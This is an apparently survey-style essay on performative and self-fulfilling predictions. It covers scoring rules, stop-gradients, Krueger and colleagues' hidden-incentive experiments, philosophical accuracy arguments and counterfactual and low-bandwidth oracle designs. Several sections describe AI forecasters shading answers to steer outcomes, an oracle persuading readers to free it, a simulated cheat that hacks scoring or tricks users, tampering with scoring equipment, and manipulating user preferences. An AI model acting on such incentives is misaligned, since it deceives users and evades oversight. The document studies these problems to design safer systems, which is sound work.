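For a thousand banks with this curve, publishing 0.1 would lead to about 100 runs and publishing 0.9 to about 900. The newspaper would be perfectly calibrated in both cases, with an expected Brier penalty of 0.09. The choice of forecast therefore determines roughly how many runs occur, and an audit of the newspaper's accuracy wouldn't reveal that influence.

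The same problem arises for an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes imagine a highly trusted oracle that predicts the stock market. People buy if it predicts a rise and sell if it predicts a fall, so either prediction would come true. Ideally, the oracle would choose the prediction that is better for humanity. But its designers would then have to give it the right goals, as they would for a system that acts in the world directly, and avoiding that task was a reason for building an oracle.

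Designers could instead let a system's starting point and search procedure determine which self-consistent forecast it reaches. Oesterheld and colleagues describe one such system, which fits its prediction to its model of the world while updating that model to take account of the prediction. The two can agree only at a self-consistent forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues think this system would probably be safer than one that chooses among such forecasts to serve a goal. It could still do harm. On the bank's curve, repeated updating from a random number between 0 and 1 would end at 0.9 in 40% of cases, and anyone who could set the starting number could choose the outcome.

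In 2019 the AI researcher Abram Demski explored these worries in a short story, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*. Its forecasting system is supposed only to be accurate, but it interferes with the world in ways nobody intended. For example, a prediction that stocks will rise makes them rise.

In *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, John_Maxwell (2019) replied that such a system wouldn't make self-fulfilling prophecies by default, because it would treat itself like any other object in the world. The essay gives the example of a stock analyst who expects Acme Corp's shares to be overvalued in a month. The analyst realises that publishing this opinion would make investors sell, and so looks for a column that would still be true after people had read it, which is an extra search that ordinary prediction doesn't include.

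In the comments, Lukas Finnveden pointed out that this depends on how the developers train the system. If they train it on a fixed set of historical records, its predictions can't affect the data they score it on. If they let it make predictions and adjust it according to what happens next, training favours versions whose predictions come true, including when the predictions themselves cause the outcome. Demski added the example of someone who often does what the system predicts. The predictions make the person's behaviour more regular, the system learns the new pattern, and the behaviour becomes more regular still, even though nobody designed the system to look for a self-consistent forecast.

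John_Maxwell's follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, describes several ways for a system to reach such forecasts without being aware of itself:

- Operators ask the same question repeatedly, and the system's data include its previous answer. The newspaper's monthly revisions work like this.
- Two systems that know nothing about themselves receive each other's predictions.
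- The system's model of the world includes some predictor that is always right. The system then revises its account of the future until that predictor's forecast agrees with the events that follow it.
- The system simulates a copy of itself, which simulates another copy, and so on until one runs out of computing power. Each copy above that point then predicts a world that has heard the prediction from the copy below.

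With the bank's curve, sixteen levels of simulation would turn a guess of 0.55 at the bottom level into 0.101, and a guess of 0.65 into 0.892. An arbitrary number left by a crashed program could therefore determine whether there is a run on the bank. The follow-up assumes that each level brings the prediction closer to a self-consistent one, which is true for the bank but not in general. Under the school-closing rule, the predictions would alternate between 0.1 and 0.9 from one level to the next.

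Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter on the first essay, proposed a simple model of this feedback. In each round the system predicts either A or B, choosing A with the probability it currently assigns to A. A happens 99% of the time when the system predicts A, and B always happens when it predicts B. The system learns from the outcomes as if its predictions had no effect on them. When it predicts A with probability a, A happens with probability 0.99a, so the only self-consistent value of a is 0. Kosoy sketches a proof that the system eventually predicts B essentially every time.

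"Eventually" can be an extremely long time. If the system starts at one half and updates by counting outcomes, its probability of predicting A, averaged over many runs, is still about 44% after a million rounds. In any single run, the first few dozen outcomes largely determine which prediction it favours for as long as anyone is likely to observe it. If predicting A always produced A, the reaction function would be f(a) = a, as in Leap, and the effect of chance in these early outcomes would be permanent. So events can settle on a value even when a forecast has the same equation as the probabilistic truth-teller.

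The commenter Bunthut, who won the essay's prize, showed that a system's assumption about how it chooses between forecasts can also confirm itself. Suppose the system contains a crude model of itself as a box that always gives whichever self-fulfilling forecast leads to the most paperclips. Someone asks how likely their digital records are to survive for a hundred years. A low answer would make them neglect those records and use more paper, so they would buy more paperclips. The system calculates that the box will give the lowest self-fulfilling probability, and since that forecast is correct once announced, the system announces it. This makes the model accurate, although nobody gave the system a goal involving paperclips. Bunthut doesn't explain why a system would start with this model, and a model of a box that picks the forecast leading to the fewest paperclips could confirm itself in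 the same way.

Demski thinks it matters a great deal whether a system explicitly searches for self-consistent forecasts. If it does, its designers must decide how it chooses among them, even if the choice is random. Otherwise they can't control the choice, and the system may drift to a self-consistent forecast or keep making predictions that turn out wrong. Demski also warns that a predictor might disrupt expectations that already work well, such as the shared expectation that money will keep its value.

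## What accuracy scores reward when the forecast has effects

All three self-consistent forecasts for the bank are correct, but a newspaper paid for accuracy would publish none of them. Suppose the newspaper knows the reaction function f and earns 1 minus the Brier penalty for each bank. If it publishes 0.1 or 0.9, its expected penalty is 0.09. If it announces that a run is certain, the probability of a run becomes 0.946 and the expected penalty is 0.054, the lowest available. That forecast is wrong, and it causes more runs than any of the correct ones.

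Oesterheld and colleagues ask what proper scoring rules, such as the Brier score, reward when the report affects the outcome. In their model, a principal pays an expert, who may be a person or an AI system, for a forecast. The expert knows f, but the principal doesn't. The expert reports the number with the highest expected score, called the performatively optimal forecast. A report is honest if it equals the probability the expert assigns to the event once the report is public, so the honest reports are exactly the self-consistent ones.

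### Why the best-scoring forecast is rarely self-consistent

Every proper scoring rule comes from a convex curve G, where G(p) is the expected score for reporting p when the probability really is p. For 1 minus the Brier penalty, G(p) = 1 − p(1 − p), which is lowest at one half and highest at 0 and 1. If the probability is q, a report of p has the expected score

S(p, q) = G(p) + g(p)(q − p),

where g(p) is the slope of G at p. This is the height at q of the straight line that touches G at p. Such a line never rises above a convex curve, so if q is fixed, the expert does best by reporting p = q.

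If q is f(p), a small increase in p changes the expected score at the rate

g′(p)(f(p) − p) + f′(p)g(p),

where g′ and f′ are the slopes of g and f. The first term rewards the expert for moving the forecast towards the probability it produces. The second rewards the expert for moving that probability to where honest forecasts score higher, which for the Brier score means towards 0 or 1.

At a self-consistent forecast, the first term is zero. The second is also zero only if the forecast has no influence at that point or if G is flat there, which for the Brier score happens only at one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, if f is a smooth function drawn at random, the probability that either happens at a self-consistent forecast is zero. The best forecast is then almost never self-consistent, unless it is exactly 0 or 1.

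Choosing a different proper scoring rule doesn't solve the problem. Under the reaction function from Leap, f(p) = p, every forecast is self-consistent. Because the expected score G is convex, some other forecast scores higher than 0.7. Tilting the line very slightly around 0.7 makes 0.7 the only self-consistent forecast, but it barely changes the scores, so that other forecast still scores higher. The same argument works for any forecast between 0 and 1.

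### The size of the errors

For the Brier score, a best forecast strictly between 0 and 1 satisfies

p − f(p) = f′(p)(p − 1/2).

The error is the slope of f times the forecast's distance from one half, so it is at most half the steepest slope of f. This limit also holds for forecasts of 0 and 1. The paper's general bound is the steepness of f times the steepness of G, divided by the curvature of G.

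Suppose that raising the forecast by ten percentage points raises the event's probability by two, and that the only self-consistent forecast is 0.7. The best-scoring forecast is about 0.767, which produces a probability of 0.713. The expert overstates the probability by about five points to reduce the expected penalty from 0.21 to 0.207. If the self-consistent forecast is 0.875, the best-scoring forecast is 1. The expert then claims to be certain of an event that has a 90% chance of happening, and the error is at its maximum of ten points. The optimal model for the biased coin exaggerated for the same reason.

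The logarithmic score, which developers use to train language models, is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave the actual outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues calculate a bound for it that works out to about 0.22 times the slope, less than half the Brier limit. The score also deters false certainty, because giving an event zero probability brings an infinite penalty if the event happens. But near 0 and 1, the forecast can still be far off when expressed as odds.

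A forecast can be nearly accurate and still be far from any self-consistent one. Suppose that a forecast of p gives an event probability f(p) = 0.024 + 0.97p for p up to 0.8, and f(p) = 0.8 for higher p. Only 0.8 is self-consistent, and its expected Brier penalty is 0.16. A forecast of 0 produces a probability of 0.024 and an expected penalty of only 0.024. An auditor would find errors of about two percentage points in forecasts of 0, and might not suspect that those forecasts had made the event rare when a forecast of 0.8 would have made it likely.

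To see how common large errors are, Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random linear reaction functions for forecasts with five possible outcomes, and the calculation finished in time for 948 of them. Under the Brier score, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the distribution it produced was 0.10, about the same as making one probability seven percentage points too high and another seven too low. In a quarter of cases the distance was above 0.138. Real audiences may react much less strongly than these random functions, so the averages can't be used to predict the errors of actual forecasters.

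### Two outcomes and three

With two outcomes, a principal who knows the maximum slope of f can make the error as small as desired. Oesterheld and colleagues use a rule with G(p) = exp(Kp)/K, for which the error is at most the maximum slope divided by K. If the maximum slope is 0.2, setting K to 20 limits the error to one percentage point.

The drawback is that accuracy matters far more for some forecasts than for others. With K = 20, a small misreport lowers the expert's score almost nine million times as much when the probability is 0.9 as when it is 0.1. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule that limits error this tightly rewards accuracy very unevenly, and that the unevenness grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. An AI system trained on such a score might learn to forecast well at one end of the scale and badly everywhere else.

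The exponential rule also favours high probabilities. If K is large enough, the newspaper would publish a number close to 0.9, because honest forecasts score higher as p rises. If the rule used 1 − p in place of p, the newspaper would publish a number close to 0.1. A principal who knows that bank runs are bad could choose this version, but would then be using the score to steer events. Under any strictly proper rule, 0.6 scores lower than at least one of the other two self-consistent forecasts, because a strictly convex curve is never highest in the middle.

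With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every reaction function with a given maximum steepness. For three outcomes, the possible forecasts form a triangle, and G is a bowl above it. Honest forecasts on the same contour line of the bowl have the same expected score. Oesterheld and colleagues construct a reaction in which moving the report along a contour shifts the actual probabilities to where G is higher and scores are better. The rule can deter this only if the contour bends sharply, and every bowl has a contour with a stretch that is too straight. When the forecast's influence is weak, their proof establishes an unavoidable error of only about 0.013 times the steepness of f. The true minimum may be higher, but the theorem alone doesn't rule out a rule accurate enough for practical use.

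### Holding the outcome fixed

Some researchers change what the expert forecasts. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), for example, concerns conditional forecasts. Others keep ordinary forecasts but change how the forecaster improves them. The forecaster calculates whether a different forecast would have scored better while treating the probability of the outcome as constant, even though the forecast influenced it.

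In machine learning, this is called a stop-gradient. A gradient is the set of slopes that training follows to improve a score, and a stop-gradient tells the software to ignore one source of change when calculating them. Applied to f(p), it removes the second term of the rate above and leaves

g′(p)(f(p) − p).

If G curves upwards everywhere, this is zero only when f(p) = p. Training can therefore settle only on a self-consistent forecast, although it may keep overshooting if its steps are too large. Repeated minimisation moves all the way to f(p), the best forecast for the current probability, so it reproduces the health agency's full corrections.

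Ordinary training can have the same effect without any special instruction. Suppose a system forecasts 0.7, and training then adjusts it to reduce its Brier penalty on the recorded outcome. The adjustment is proportional to 1 − 0.7 if the event happens and to 0 − 0.7 if it doesn't. On average it is proportional to f(0.7) − 0.7, because the calculation holds each recorded outcome fixed, as if no other forecast could have changed it.

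Other methods try different forecasts and favour those that scored well. These do take account of influence, because each score includes the forecast's effect on the outcome. On the bank's curve, small adjustments with a stop-gradient lead to a forecast of 0.1 or 0.9, as the newspaper's monthly revisions did, while a thorough search by trial and error leads to 1. Two developers could therefore end up with very different forecasters from the same score and the same banks.

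A prediction market can achieve something similar by dividing the influence among many traders. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, in a simple model, the market's forecast is close to self-consistent if each trader has little weight. No trader can then gain much by moving the outcome, so each does best by predicting it.

### Training loops that reveal an incentive

A stop-gradient keeps one calculation from rewarding influence, but another part of training may still reward it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike tested this with deliberately simple tasks in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020). They call an incentive hidden if a system could score better by doing something but learns as if it couldn't.

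In one task, a system repeatedly predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best predictions are 0 and 0. But if the system predicts more than 0.5 for one of the numbers, the other stops varying in the next round and becomes easy to predict. Systems given ordinary training almost never learned to do this, because the training adjusted them only to reduce the current error.

The researchers then kept the same measure of error but added population-based training, which trains several copies of a system side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best fifth and varies their settings at random. With large populations, the systems often learned to make the bad prediction. A copy that predicted less accurately in one round had easier numbers to predict in the next, so it was more likely to survive selection.

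A second task showed that an incentive can also appear without an outer loop of this kind. In each round, a system either cooperates or defects. Defecting adds half a point in the current round but subtracts a full point in the next. The researchers used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, and set it to count only the current reward. It should therefore have defected, but in three of five runs it cooperated about 80–90% of the time. The system usually repeated its last action, so most of its cooperation followed cooperation and earned 0, while most of its defection followed defection and lost half a point. Its estimates therefore overstated the value of cooperating.

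Krueger and colleagues proposed moving each system to a different copy of the environment after every round, so that another system benefits from any sacrifice. This nearly eliminated the problem in most versions of the two tasks. It didn't work well in a simulated news service, where population-based training had produced recommenders that were more accurate but also changed users' interests faster and further. The researchers had built the users' reactions into the simulation, so it shows how training can exploit them, not how strong they are in reality.

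Krueger and colleagues also warned that a system trained on human feedback could improve its score by changing people's preferences. Later papers, such as *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), took up this concern for language models. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) stresses that incentives depend on the whole training setup as well as the objective, and that a system may have an incentive without acting on it.

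### Caie's accuracy argument

Philosophers face a similar choice about which credences are rational. According to accuracy-first epistemology, credences are better the closer they are to the truth, and the rules of rational belief are good ways to get them closer. A standard argument for coherence, from James Joyce's work in 1998, is that for any incoherent credences there are others that would be more accurate however the world turned out.

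Caie objected that this comparison includes worlds that couldn't be actual if the person had the credences being scored. A person's credence in π, the probabilistic liar, determines whether π is true, so Caie scores credences only in the world that would result from adopting them. Let x be the credence in π and y the credence in its negation.

- If x is below 1/2, π is true and the total Brier penalty is (1 − x)² + y², which is always more than 0.25.
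- If x is at least 1/2, π is false and the penalty is x² + (1 − y)². The lowest possible value is 0.25, at x = 1/2 and y = 1.

Under Caie's criterion, the best credences are therefore 1/2 in π and 1 in its negation. These add up to 1.5, so they are incoherent. The best coherent credences, 1/2 in each, have a penalty of 0.5.

Campbell-Moore shows that the criterion recommends a credence of 1/2 in π but 0 in "π or 0 = 1", although the two are equivalent. For the sentence "Your credence in this sentence is at most 1/2", it recommends exactly 1/2. The sentence is then true, but the person is only half confident of a fact about their own credence, so introspection fails even if we give up coherence. If credences could be negative, the criterion would recommend −1/4 for a sentence that is true exactly when its credence is between −1/4 and 1/2, because −1/4 makes the sentence false and is closer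 to 0 than 1/2 is.

In a related problem from Hilary Greaves, a woman called Emily can see a child playing in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse, and each will come out with probability 1 − x/2, where x is Emily's credence that the first child is there. If she is certain that the first child is there, each of the ten has an even chance of coming out, and her expected Brier penalty is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she is certain that the first child is not there, all ten will come out, which she can predict perfectly, so her only penalty is 1, for being wrong about the first child.

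### Judging credences from where one stands

Konek and Levinstein (2017), in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, reply that Greaves's story conflates the act of adopting a credence with the state of having it. They borrow the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a man who shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the man buys margarine when butter is on his list, the mistake is in his shopping, but if the detective then writes down butter, that mistake is in the record. Actions should make the world fit our desires, but beliefs, like the detective's record, should fit the world. Konek and Levinstein accept that denying that the child is there would get Emily what she wants if she only wants accuracy. They still consider the resulting belief irrational, because causing events that make beliefs accurate doesn't make a belief good.

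Campbell-Moore agrees and proposes that people should judge possible credences from the standpoint of their present ones. Suppose someone has a credence of 1/3 in π. That makes π true, and a person who knows their own credence can work this out, so from their standpoint the most accurate credence in π is 1. Once they adopt it, π is false, and the most accurate credence is 0. The recommendations then alternate between 0 and 1, as the values of π do in revision theory when only the latest stage counts.

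Campbell-Moore also considers a more traditional version, in which people use their current credences to calculate an expected penalty. Anyone with coherent credences would then keep them, including a person with credences of 1/3 in π and 2/3 in its negation. Campbell-Moore finds this too permissive because Sophie could keep her credences, even though she is certain that a coin landed tails and also certain that her own credence in heads is 1.

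### How closely the two debates match

Caie looks for the credence c with the best score S(c, f(c)), which defines a performatively optimal forecast. Campbell-Moore holds the present credence b fixed and looks for the c with the best score S(c, f(b)). If the best c is b itself, then f(b) = b, so b is performatively stable. Oesterheld and colleagues draw a similar parallel with two theories that Greaves discusses. An evidential theory, which scores each credence against what adopting it would indicate about the world, gives the optimal forecast. A causal theory that requires a credence to remain best after deliberation gives a self-consistent forecast.

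Greaves's version of Alice's promotion is a poor test of the match. Her chance of promotion is 1 − x, so her expected Brier penalty is

(2x − 1)² + x(1 − x) = 3x² − 3x + 1,

which is lowest at x = 1/2, the only self-consistent credence. The two criteria agree because this credence happens to be where G is flat. If her boss were less contrary and her chance were 0.9 − 0.5x, they would disagree. In Leap, where the penalty is x(1 − x), only 0 and 1 are optimal, but every credence is stable.

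| Case | Chance given credence x | Stable (Campbell-Moore) | Optimal (Caie) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion, Greaves's version | 1 − x | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Promotion, less contrary boss | 0.9 − 0.5x | 0.6 | 0.575 |
| Leap | x | Every credence | 0 and 1 |
| Promotion, threshold version | 1 if x < 0.5, otherwise 0 | None | 0.5 |

Incoherence is a harder test, because a forecaster who reports a probability distribution can't announce 1/2 for an event and 1 for its negation. But suppose a health agency publishes separate numbers for "outbreak" and "no outbreak", and officials prevent an outbreak whenever the first number is at least 1/2. If the agency is scored by the Brier score on both numbers, it does best by announcing 1/2 and 1, the credences that Caie's criterion recommends for π and its negation. The match therefore holds as long as the forecaster and the believer have the same options.

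In Krueger and colleagues' first task, a machine-learning system can give up accuracy on one number to make another easier to predict, much as Emily would deny one child's presence to predict ten others. Systems given ordinary training did not make this trade, but those given population-based training often did. Whether performative stability matches Campbell-Moore's view depends on the version of that view. If people use their present credences to calculate an expected penalty, every coherent credence is stable, whereas a performatively stable forecast must equal the probability it produces.

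The reasons for preferring stability don't carry over so easily to published forecasts. Konek and Levinstein's argument applies to beliefs, but publishing a forecast is an action, and they hold that actions should be judged by their effects. A newspaper that prints a probability of 1 for the bank can privately believe 0.946, which is exactly right. Its forecast misleads readers and makes a run more likely, but neither is a fault in the newspaper's belief.

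## Oracles scored only when nobody reads the answer

A forecaster can gain by steering an event only if its score depends on what happens after people read the forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed an oracle whose score never does. They call it a counterfactual oracle, and it handles each question in four steps:

1. The oracle produces an answer, which nobody reads yet.
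2. A random device decides whether to erase the answer. The probability of erasure, ε, is small.
3. If the device spares the answer, the operators give the oracle a reward of zero and switch it off. Only then do they read the answer.
4. If the device erases the answer, nobody ever reads it. An automated system keeps a hidden copy, waits to see what happens, and rewards the oracle according to a proper scoring rule.

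Let b be the probability of the event when nobody reads the answer. A report of p then earns ε × S(p, b) on average, whereas ordinary scoring pays S(p, f(p)). A small increase in p changes the oracle's average reward at the rate

ε × g′(p)(b − p).

The term f′(p)g(p), which rewarded steering under ordinary scoring, disappears because b doesn't depend on the oracle's report, so the best report is p = b. A small ε shrinks every reward in the same proportion, so it doesn't change which report is best. This oracle has exactly one best answer both for the school-closing rule, which has no self-consistent forecast, and for the bank, which has three.

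Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) show the same result in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, using diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. Under ordinary scoring, arrows run from the answer to the world and from the world to the reward. An oracle could then be rewarded for predicting that a company's shares will soon be worthless, if the prediction bankrupts the company. The counterfactual oracle's reward depends on a second copy of the world in which nobody reads the answer, so no arrow runs from the answer to that copy.

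Armstrong and O'Rourke wanted the design to work even for an oracle intelligent enough to write a message that would persuade its readers to set it free. Such a message earns nothing, because people read it only after the oracle has received a reward of zero. This argument assumes that the oracle can't manipulate the automated scoring and maximizes only its reward for the current question. The scoring system must also be able to check the answer after an erasure. If someone asks whether a medical treatment will work, a doctor has to test the treatment even though nobody has read the prediction.

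Armstrong later described a version without rewards, after Paul Christiano asked whether the design needed them. In this version, the system receives a series of observations and predicts the next one. The record shows which earlier predictions the device erased, and the system always calculates

P(next observation | record so far, this prediction erased).

The same system can also predict the next observation without assuming an erasure. The gap between the two predictions suggests how strongly the answer would influence the outcome.

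*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* describes the idea in machine learning terms. The erased cases are training examples, and in the other cases people use the system. The random choice comes after the system answers, so the answer can't depend on which kind of case it is.

### Short lists of answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but makes the oracle choose from a short list, such as "yes" and "no" or the names of some companies, so it can't compose a persuasive message. Combining oracles can bring back the danger, because two oracles that each choose among 32 answers can together send any of 1,024 messages. They might cooperate on a harmful one if nobody can check each half separately.

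The list doesn't prevent self-fulfilling answers. If an oracle may say only 0.1 or 0.9 about the bank, both answers score equally well, so the score doesn't determine which one it gives. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer stays the same after the oracle gives it. The worst questions are those where naming an unlikely outcome makes it likely.

### A simulation of the designs

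Armstrong compared the designs in a simulation where an oracle predicts a number between −5 and 5 and the prediction x influences the outcome. The average outcome is

- 2x + 2 if x is at most −1,
- x + 1 if x is between −1 and 1,
- −x²/2 + 19x/6 − 2/3 if x is above 1.

Only −2 and 4 are self-consistent. The outcome also varies randomly around its average, with a standard deviation of zero for predictions up to −2.5, 1 for predictions above −2.5 and up to 1, and x for predictions above 1. Armstrong made an exception at 2.5, which stands for a prediction that hacks the system or tricks its users and so always scores perfectly.

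| Design | Prediction it settled on | Average outcome if people read it | Expected squared error if people read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4 in 69.3% of runs, −5 in the rest | 4 or −8 | 16 or 9 |
| Low-bandwidth (11 whole numbers) | −2 in 50.3% of runs, −3 in the rest | −2 or −4 | 1 |
| Longer list (101 numbers) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Counterfactual | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The ordinary oracle ignored its own influence. It started at a random number and predicted the average of the outcomes so far. Its errors shrank near 4 and grew near −2, so runs that began below −2 generally fell to the lower limit. It ended with much larger errors than it had made while learning.

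The low-bandwidth oracle tried each whole number in turn for 1,000 rounds, then kept the one with the smallest average error. It missed the cheat only because Armstrong had put the cheat between two whole numbers. When it could choose from 101 numbers, in steps of 0.1, it found the cheat and kept using it.

The simulation replaced one in ten of the counterfactual oracle's predictions with 0, and the oracle learned only from those rounds. It quickly settled on predicting 1, the average outcome after a 0. It gained nothing from the cheat, which doesn't work when the prediction is replaced. But when people read the prediction of 1, the average outcome is 2.

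### An answer about a different world

In their 2017 paper, Armstrong and O'Rourke report a similar gap after training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people read a prediction, the company earns 70% of what it would have earned anyway plus 60% of the predicted profit. For a company that would earn 6 if nobody read the prediction, the oracle predicts 6. When people read this, the company earns 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. The self-consistent forecast would have been 10.5. The network's error on erased predictions fell to zero, but its error on the others did not. Its predictions would still rank the companies correctly, because reading them raises every company's profit by the same 30%.

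Heitzig (2026) objects in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* that such an answer describes the wrong world, since anyone who reads it knows that the device didn't erase it. Whether the objection matters depends on what the reader wants to know.

Erasure is easiest to justify for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating predictions. Suppose the school-closing rule is in force and the government leaves the schools open if it receives no forecast. The oracle answers 0.9, the schools close, and the probability of an epidemic falls to 0.1. The answer is far from the resulting probability, but it gives the risk of leaving the schools open. To judge whether closure is worthwhile, the government also needs the 0.1, which this oracle doesn't supply.

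The answer is misleading when the reader's own prospects depend on how people react to it. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her start-up is to succeed, and her investors see the answer too. Without an answer, the probability is 0.4. If the oracle announces 0.4, effort and investment fall, and the probability drops to about 0.31. If she would gain $200,000 from success and lose $100,000 from failure, going ahead has an expected gain of $20,000 at 0.4 but an expected loss of about $7,000 at 0.31. The oracle's answer is correct for the case where no answer is given, but it leads her into a bad investment.

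A commenter on *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles* replies that an oracle that isn't looking for self-fulfilling answers will, with luck, influence events only slightly. This is reasonable when few people act on the answer. But erasure removes only the oracle's incentive to influence events. Its answers still inform people who act, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes of oracles in general. Heitzig considers this influence the whole point of consulting an oracle, and proposes reporting a set of probabilities that allows for it.

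### More than one oracle

When one oracle's answer is erased, people can still read the answers of other oracles. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts a world in which people can't read its answer but can read the other oracle's. The two answers are in equilibrium only if they are self-consistent.

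The bank shows how much depends on the erasure rate. Suppose that the probability of a run is 0.2 if depositors read no forecast. A single counterfactual oracle would answer 0.2. Now suppose there are two oracles, each with its own random device, and depositors react to either one's forecast as they would to the newspaper's. If each device erases one answer in ten, then after one oracle's answer disappears, people still read the other's 90% of the time. If both oracles settle on the same number p, it has to satisfy

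p = 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × f(p).

The only solution is about 0.116, which is much closer to the self-consistent forecast of 0.1 than to 0.2. If each device erases one answer in a hundred, there are three solutions, at about 0.10, 0.62 and 0.88. So when erasure is rare, the original problem of several self-fulfilling forecasts almost completely returns.

A single organisation can cause the same trouble by asking again after an erasure. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against this, but Rubi and Johannes expect that operators who want an answer will rephrase the question. In the comments on *Oracle paper*, a reader asked why the oracle shouldn't assume that the device will erase all its future answers too. Armstrong replied that such a world is very improbable and that the frustrated user in it may behave strangely. With ten questions and an erasure rate of one in ten, the probability that every answer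 is erased is one in ten billion.

Competing companies could use the same random draw, so that all their answers on a topic disappear together, but they would have to agree to do so. Rubi and Johannes suggest giving people a fixed answer from a much simpler system, which leaves them less reason to look for another oracle. The oracle then predicts what happens when people read the simple system's answer. The 0 in Armstrong's simulation worked the same way.

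### Learning from few erasures

Frequent erasure would help with these problems, but each erasure deprives someone of an answer they wanted. Rare erasure makes learning slow. An oracle that makes one forecast a week and has one in a hundred erased gets a training example about every two years. For US presidential elections, even erasing one forecast in ten would provide only about one example every forty years.

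*Problems with Counterfactual Oracles* adds that the long series of zero rewards could confuse a system trying to learn which answers are good. According to replies there, the operators can skip training whenever people read the answer, and can train the oracle on other data first so that the erased cases only have to correct for later changes. Armstrong and O'Rourke also allow the oracle to answer many questions at once, so that one erasure provides many scores.

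*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* avoids real erasures. Its oracle chooses the answer that would score best in a modelled world where people see a blank screen. Because no answer is really erased, the oracle has no records of how people react to a blank screen. The paper suggests using records from occasions when people received the answer to an unrelated question, which told them just as little about the current one.

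### Systems that work out self-fulfilling answers

A very capable system might work out that its answers can be self-fulfilling even if training never rewarded such answers. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* lists this kind of problem under "inner alignment", the question of whether a trained system pursues the goal its training rewarded. The discussion beneath it compares a system that tries to predict accurately with one that tries to make the scoring equipment register a low error. The two behave identically as long as neither can tamper with the equipment, so developers can't tell from the scores which one they have.

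Random erasure offers some protection. A system that gives a worse answer to influence events scores lower whenever the device erases that answer, and it can't predict when that will happen. Training on one question at a time therefore discourages this behaviour. The protection weakens if the system can predict which answers will be erased, or if developers select among whole systems by their record over many questions, as in the population-based training that Krueger and colleagues tested. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that a system can learn to predict the consequences of its answers without training that rewards it for those consequences. These replies are convincing about what training rewards, but they don't guarantee what a trained system will do.

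### Erasure and typed languages

Erasure breaks the loop by changing the question from how likely a run is if people read the answer to how likely it is if they don't. A typed language also breaks a loop, by preventing a sentence from mentioning its own probability.

One can build a hierarchy of oracles like Alfred Tarski's hierarchy of languages. The first oracle predicts what happens if nobody reads anything, the second predicts what happens if people read the first one's answer, and so on, so no oracle has to predict the effect of its own answer. Under the school-closing rule, the answers alternate between 0.9 and 0.1, as they did for a system that simulates copies of itself. For the bank, they start at 0.2, 0.158, 0.130 and 0.113 and approach 0.1.

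The comparison fails because erasure leaves open a question that a typed language removes. Once a language excludes π, the probabilistic liar, nobody has to say whether π is true. But after depositors read the oracle's 0.2, the bank will still either suffer a run or not, and the probability of a run is now 0.158. A typed language also excludes harmless sentences along with the paradoxical ones, while erasure doesn't change harmless forecasts, because the probability of rain is the same whether or not anyone reads the forecast.

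Erasure also removes only the influence that passes through readers. Suppose someone asks a counterfactual oracle, "Will your answer to this question be a probability below one half?" If it answers 0.3, the correct reply is "yes", even if nobody sees the answer. The probability b now depends on p, so the argument that p = b is the best report no longer applies. Under the Brier score, the oracle does best by answering one half, the credence that Caie's criterion recommends for π. To avoid the problem, the designers would have to ban the question, as a typed language does.

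## Forecasts conditional on the reaction

A counterfactual oracle forecasts only what would happen if nobody read its answer. A forecaster can instead give a separate forecast for each way people might respond. For example, a health agency could publish one probability of an epidemic if the government orders social distancing and another if it doesn't. Climate scientists already do something similar when they predict average global temperatures under several air pollution scenarios.

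*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, by Philip Boeken, Onno Zoeter and Joris Mooij, uses this idea to solve the prophet's dilemma, in which no single forecast of the epidemic is correct. In that example, distancing always prevents the epidemic, so the correct probability of many cases is 1 without distancing and 0 with it. If policymakers choose whichever policy has the lower forecast, they order distancing, and there are few cases.

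Even a contrarian government can't make this pair of forecasts wrong. If it does nothing out of spite, there will be many cases, which had probability 1 in the forecast for doing nothing. The government only decides which of the two forecasts people can check.

Conditional statements about the paradoxes, such as "Alice will be promoted if her credence in the promotion is below one half", are equally harmless. But Alice still needs some attitude to the promotion itself, and her boss reacts to that attitude, whereas an agency can decline to publish an unconditional forecast.

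### When conditioning works

Let F be the published forecast, A the response and Y the outcome. A conditional forecast gives a probability F(Y | A = a) for every possible response a. The outcome is forecast-invariant given the response if, once we know the response, it makes no difference which forecast the agency published:

P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A).

A causal graph, which has an arrow from each cause to its effects, can show whether the outcome Y is independent of the forecast F given the response A, written Y ⊥ F | A. It is independent if the forecast affects the outcome only through the response (F → A → Y) and nothing else influences both the response and the outcome.

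Boeken and colleagues prove that for any causal graph of this kind, four statements are equivalent:

1. Every model with that graph has a forecast that is correct for all the responses that can occur once the forecaster publishes it.
2. Every such model has a forecast that is correct for all responses, including those that can't occur.
3. In every such model, P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A).
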